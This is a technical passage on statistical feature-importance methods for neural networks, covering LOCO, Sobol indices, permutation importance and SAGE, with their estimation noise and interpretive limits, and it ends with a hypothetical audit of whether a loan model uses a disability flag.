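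Some intervals are meant to describe the true relationship in the population, which requires the excess risk to shrink quickly as the data grow. *Reliable and Scalable Variable Importance Estimation via Warm-Start and Early Stopping* (Sun and Raskutti, 2024) constructs such intervals for a faster version of LOCO, which replaces the removed feature with its mean, starts from the original network's weights, and trains for only a few more steps. This avoids most of the computation of full retraining and fits the data better than using the original network without further training.

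Researchers disagree about how quickly a network's error shrinks as training data grows. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* cites results suggesting that, with d features and n training examples, the typical error shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)). With 20 features, halving the error would then take more than four million times as much data. For very wide networks of a particular kind, Sun and Raskutti derive a faster rate, which would halve the error with about four times as much data.

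The difference comes largely from their assumptions. Sun and Raskutti assume, for "purely theoretical convenience", that the true relationship belongs to a restricted class of smooth functions. Learning might also be faster than the pessimistic rate if the data depend on only a few underlying quantities. An analyst can't tell from the interval whether either condition holds, so an interval close to zero may still come from a network that hasn't learned the feature's effect.

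### The noise floor of Sobol indices

With thousands of inputs, sampling noise can hide small Sobol indices even when the model is fixed. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, studied this for networks that run on analogue hardware. Their inputs are random errors in the networks' weights rather than data features, but models with thousands of features have the same sampling problem.

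The usual two-table method would need 174 million model runs for 174,128 weights and N = 1,000. Portone and colleagues instead use the same N runs for every input. For each input, they sort the runs into bins by that input's value, average the output variance within the bins, and divide by the total variance. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the first-order index.

If an input has no effect, the average output still differs from bin to bin by chance. Estimates of its index therefore scatter around zero, and some are negative. For N runs split into M equally filled bins, and an output that isn't too skewed, their standard deviation is about √(2(M − 1))/N. With 50 bins and 1,000 runs, this is 0.01. If 1,000 inputs had no effect, their positive estimates alone would add up to about 4, although the true indices can't add up to more than 1.

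Portone and colleagues found this problem in a test function with 1,000 inputs. They estimated the noise from the negative values and discarded every index below four standard deviations of that noise.

| Model runs | Sum of all positive estimates | Sum of estimates above the cut-off | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.37 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

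Without a cut-off, noise makes the sum far too high. But a cut-off also removes many inputs with small real effects, so the first two sums are only about half the true value.

The noise for inputs with no effect shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many runs lower the cut-off to a tenth. With 50 bins, an index of 0.001 reaches the cut-off at about 40,000 runs. The size of the index is still less certain than whether the input has an effect, because the error of a nonzero index shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

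The bins can also lower the estimate of a large index. For X₁ + X₂² + X₁·X₂ with standard normal inputs, X₂ has a true first-order index of 0.5. With 50 equally filled bins, the estimate was still clearly too low after 100,000 runs. The outermost bins cover wide ranges of X₂, and the method counts the effect of X₂ within each bin as the effect of other inputs. Bins of equal width reduced the error in this example.

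Portone and colleagues then applied the method to two networks. The smaller one detects bright spots in satellite images and has 10,696 weights. After 50,000 runs, 209 weights had indices above the cut-off, and these indices summed to 0.96. Lowering the cut-off to three standard deviations raised the sum to 1.14, but true indices cannot sum to more than 1. Estimates that are too high are more likely to pass the cut-off, so the retained indices tend to be inflated.

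The larger network classifies small colour photographs and has 174,128 weights. Errors in programming the hardware lowered its average accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. Portone and colleagues used the accuracy on 1,000 test images as the output and ran the network 750,000 times with different random errors. They found 1,205 weights with indices above a cut-off of 0.000048, and 768 of these were in a single layer.

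The 1,205 indices add up to 0.28, leaving 72% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Portone and colleagues expect interactions between weights to account for much of it. But the separate effects of the other 172,923 weights could account for all of it if their average index were 0.000004, less than a tenth of the cut-off.

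## How can one check whether a low score means an unused feature?

A score of exactly zero doesn't always mean that the model ignores the feature, even when there is no sampling noise. The analyst first has to know what a zero from a given method implies, and can then run checks that each look for one cause of a low score.

### What a zero permits one to infer

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use that term for a precise statement of what makes a feature irrelevant. Three such statements matter here:

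- The model doesn't use the feature: changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are.
- The feature has no association with the target alone: knowing it tells us nothing about Y.
- The feature has no association with the target given the rest: it tells us nothing about Y once we know all the other features.

Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the first and third coincide if the model's formula gives the target exactly and the other features don't determine this one. Real data contain noise, so the analyst usually has to distinguish them.

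The next table shows what each score reveals about the model, together with the rules for association from the guide by Ewald and colleagues. "Ideal" means the model is the best possible predictor for its loss, and the rules for a score of zero also require cross-entropy loss.

| Score | What a non-zero score shows | What a zero shows |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | The model uses the feature. Association alone, if the feature is independent of the others among records with the same outcome | No association alone, if the model is ideal and the feature is independent of the others, both overall and among records with the same outcome |
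| Conditional permutation | The model uses the feature. Association given the rest, for any model | No association given the rest, if the model is ideal |
| LOCO | Association given the rest, if both models are ideal | No association given the rest, if both models are ideal |
| Model trained on the feature alone | Association alone, if the model is ideal | No association alone, if the model is ideal |
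| Conditional SAGE | Association given at least one set of other features, if the model is ideal | No association given any set, if the model is ideal |
| Marginal SAGE | The model uses the feature | No rule in the guide |

These rules apply to exact scores, so an analyst who has only estimates also needs a confidence interval. None of the zeros in the table shows that the model ignores the feature. For example, an earlier section showed that a pure noise feature can have a permutation importance of zero even though the network has learned to respond to it.

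The conditions are also needed to interpret non-zero scores. In one of Ewald and colleagues' counterexamples, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, both are unrelated to Y, and the model outputs X₁ − X₂. On the unshuffled data, the output is always 0 and the squared error is 1. Shuffling X₁ raises the error to 3, so X₁ has an importance of 2 even though it has no association with the target. The score correctly shows that the formula contains X₁.

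A zero score is less informative under squared error than under cross-entropy. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) point out in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, under squared error, a zero from LOCO or conditional permutation means only that the feature doesn't change the target's average once the other features are known.

### The minimal axiom

The minimal axiom of Reyero Lobo and colleagues, described in the first section, requires a feature's score to be zero exactly when the feature has no association with the target given the other features. It does not specify how large nonzero scores should be.

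Conditional SAGE fails this axiom. If Y = X₁, and X₁ and X₂ are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, the axiom requires a value of zero for X₂, but its SAGE value is 0.6²/2 = 0.18. As with the Shapley effect of an unused feature in an earlier section, X₂ gets credit in the order where it comes first. With an ideal model, no contribution is negative, so a single positive one makes the average positive.

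The total Sobol index passes because it measures a feature only in the last position in the order. Its numerator is E[Var(m | X₋ⱼ)], where m is the best predictor from all the features, and this is zero only if m does not vary once the features other than Xⱼ are fixed. If the features affect only the target's average, or its probability for a yes-or-no target, that is equivalent to Xⱼ having no association with the target given the rest. (Reyero Lobo and colleagues also write the numerator with Y in place of m, but that version would be positive even for a useless feature if the target is noisy.) For an ideal model under squared error, LOCO and half the conditional permutation score both equal E[Var(m | X₋ⱼ)], so they pass too.

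Even when a method's exact score satisfies the axiom, its estimates can still violate it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues added an artificial feature to the bike rental data that had a correlation of 0.9 with a combination of the real features but no information of its own. Its permutation importance was zero, but its LOCO estimates varied widely between training runs and were often nonzero.

The axiom suits variable selection, but someone looking for proxies for a protected attribute may prefer a score that violates it, because a proxy can be redundant and still cause harm.

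### The dispute over marginal SAGE

Ewald and colleagues consider the simplest score based on marginal removal, which is the fall in loss when the model receives one feature and all the others are averaged out. If the features are independent and the model is ideal, a non-zero score implies that the feature is associated with the target when the other features are ignored. No score can test for both this kind of association and association given the other features, so they conclude that this score is unsuitable for testing the latter. For the full marginal SAGE value, they say they "cannot give clear guidance".

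Their caution comes partly from a simulation with two nearly identical features unrelated to the target. A linear model with interactions learned the term 0.36·X₁ − 0.36·X₂, which is close to zero on real records but not on artificial ones. Most features of this model had negative marginal SAGE values. Similarly, Luther, König and Grosse-Wentrup (2023), in *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning*, consider marginal sampling unsuitable for learning about the data because it can create unrealistic records, so they use conditional SAGE.

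Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that training has already filtered the features, so the model is not an arbitrary function. If a feature adds nothing to the rest, the ideal model ignores it, and marginal removal gives it zero however strongly it correlates with the others. They conclude that marginal SAGE and permutation importance both satisfy the minimal axiom. They attribute the 0.36 terms to estimation error caused by near copies, and their framework excludes features that are exact functions of others. They tested permutation importance on many kinds of model with correlations of up to 0.9. Irrelevant features had negligible scores, although neural networks and nearest-neighbour models sometimes gave them small positive ones.

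Their argument for marginal SAGE establishes only half of the axiom: a feature that adds nothing scores zero. The other half, that a zero implies the feature adds nothing, is false. In an ideal linear model under squared error, adding Xⱼ to a set S changes the value function by

2βⱼCov(Xⱼ, Y) − βⱼ²Var(Xⱼ) − 2βⱼCov(Xⱼ, f_S),

where βⱼ is the coefficient of Xⱼ. Each of the other features comes before Xⱼ in half of the orders, so on average the last two terms add up to −βⱼCov(Xⱼ, f). For an ideal model this equals −βⱼCov(Xⱼ, Y), which leaves

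marginal SAGE value = βⱼ·Cov(Xⱼ, Y).

The value is therefore zero if the model ignores the feature or if the feature is uncorrelated with the target. The table gives the scores of X₂ in an example of each case, with normally distributed features of variance 1 and an ideal model.

| | Y = X₁, correlation 0.6 | Y = X₁ − 0.5·X₂, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Association of X₂ with Y alone | Yes | No |
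| Association of X₂ with Y given X₁ | No | Yes |
| Permutation importance | 0 | 0.5 |
| Numerator of the total Sobol index | 0 | 0.19 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Marginal SAGE | 0 | 0 |

In the second example, the negative effect of X₂ exactly cancels the positive association it has through X₁. The model relies on X₂, yet the marginal SAGE value of X₂ is zero. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right that, in an ideal model, correlation alone doesn't give a useless feature a nonzero marginal score, and their claim for permutation importance holds in both directions. For marginal SAGE, it was safer to give no rule, as the guide did.

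### Auditing a loan model

In a hypothetical audit, a bank's network predicts how far each applicant will fall behind on a loan. An auditor has 10,000 recent records and wants to know whether the network uses a disability flag, which is set for 200 of the applicants. The flag's permutation importance is 0.008, while income's is 2. The estimate from a single shuffle has a standard error of about 0.005, so the flag's true importance could easily be zero.

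The auditor sees only the scores, but we can look at the formula:

f = −income + length × (flag + 2·area).

Income is standardised. Length is 1 for long loans and −1 for short ones, with half the applicants in each group. Area is 1 for the 200 applicants who live in a few postcodes with supported housing, and 180 of them have the flag. Income and length are independent of each other and of everything else.

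The network learned this formula from 1,000 loans made during a recession. In the recent data, the area has no effect of its own, and the true relationship is

Y = −income + 2 × length × flag + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. For a disabled applicant in one of these postcodes, the network therefore adds 3 to the prediction for a long loan, where 2 would be right, and subtracts 3 for a short one.

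**Do opposite effects cancel?** The flag's first-order Sobol index is 0 because its effects on long and short loans cancel. Its total index is 0.018 when the auditor draws the features independently, so the network uses the flag, but only in combination with another feature. Comparing average predictions would have missed this, because disabled and other applicants have the same average. But the predictions for disabled applicants are spread about three times as widely, which violates demographic parity. Raskutti and colleagues treat this fairness criterion as a case of no association alone, with the prediction in place of the target. If the total index had also been zero, the auditor would still have had to check the sample size, because the flag differs in only about 39 of every 1,000 pairs of rows.

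**Does the loss hide the response?** The auditor next repeats the permutation with the network's own predictions as the target. The flag's score rises from 0.008 to 0.039, while income's stays at 2. The flag's first score was lower because the network's predictions are too extreme for the 180 disabled applicants in the area. Losing the flag usually moves their predictions from 3 to the correct value of 2, or from −3 to −2, which offsets most of the added error elsewhere. So the loss-based score understates the response, but 0.039 is still only 2% of income's score. The remaining checks, apart from retraining, use the network's predictions as the target.

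**Is the feature rare?** Among the 200 disabled applicants alone, the flag's score is 0.98, about half of income's. Its overall score is low largely because 98% of applicants don't have the flag. If the data contain no disabled applicants, the auditor can switch the flag on for everyone and rerun the network. In this example, that changes every prediction by 1. Raskutti and colleagues similarly measure a model's use of a feature by the largest change in output the feature can cause while the others stay fixed. If switching the flag on had changed no predictions, the auditor could conclude that the network doesn't use the flag for applicants like these, but could not rule out that disability affects its predictions in some other way.

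**Does another feature share the effect?** To find features that can stand in for the flag, the auditor tries to predict it from the other features. The area alone identifies 180 of the 200 disabled applicants, with 20 false alarms. Shuffling the flag and area together gives a score of 0.34 over all applicants and 8.0 among disabled applicants, four times income's score. The joint score doesn't show which of the two features is responsible, and the auditor can miss a stand-in that is spread over many features. The auditor could also score each candidate by what it reveals about disability that no other feature does, which Raskutti and colleagues call proxy fairness, but two interchangeable stand-ins would then both score zero.

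A conditional shuffle tests what the flag adds beyond its stand-in, area. It exchanges flags only among applicants with the same value of area, and the flag's score falls from 0.039 to 0.008. All of the remaining score depends on the 40 applicants who have the flag or live in the area, but not both. A score of zero would not have shown that the network ignores the flag, because a feature with an exact copy always gets a conditional score of zero. With actual repayments as the target, the conditional score is 0.015. By the guide's rule for conditional permutation, this shows that the flag carries information about repayment that the postcode doesn't, even though the network is far from ideal.

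Suppose the bank retrains its network on the same recession data without the flag. The new network gives the area an effect of 2.9, and the squared error on the recent data rises by only 0.011, from 1.028 to 1.039. But the network would still move the predictions of 180 of the 200 disabled applicants, by 2.9 instead of 3. LOCO's low score therefore shows that the bank can replace the flag with little loss of accuracy, not that the flag's effect is small. Retraining without both the flag and the area removes the effect and raises the error by 0.052.

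**Would another training run give the same answer?** Only four of the 1,000 recession applicants had the flag or lived in the area, but not both, so the training data barely determine how to divide the effect. The auditor trains four more networks from different starting weights:

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of flag | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Effect of area | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
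| Score of flag | 0.039 | 0.157 | 0.0004 | 0.088 | 0.006 |
| Joint score of flag and area | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Squared error on recent data | 1.028 | 1.020 | 1.042 | 1.023 | 1.037 |

The flag's score varies by a factor of 400 among networks of similar accuracy, while the joint score hardly changes. An auditor who had only the third network would correctly find that it barely uses the flag, but the next network the bank trains does use it. Training several networks doesn't reveal mistakes they all share. All five move disabled applicants in the area by 3 instead of the correct 2, because they were all trained on data from the same recession.
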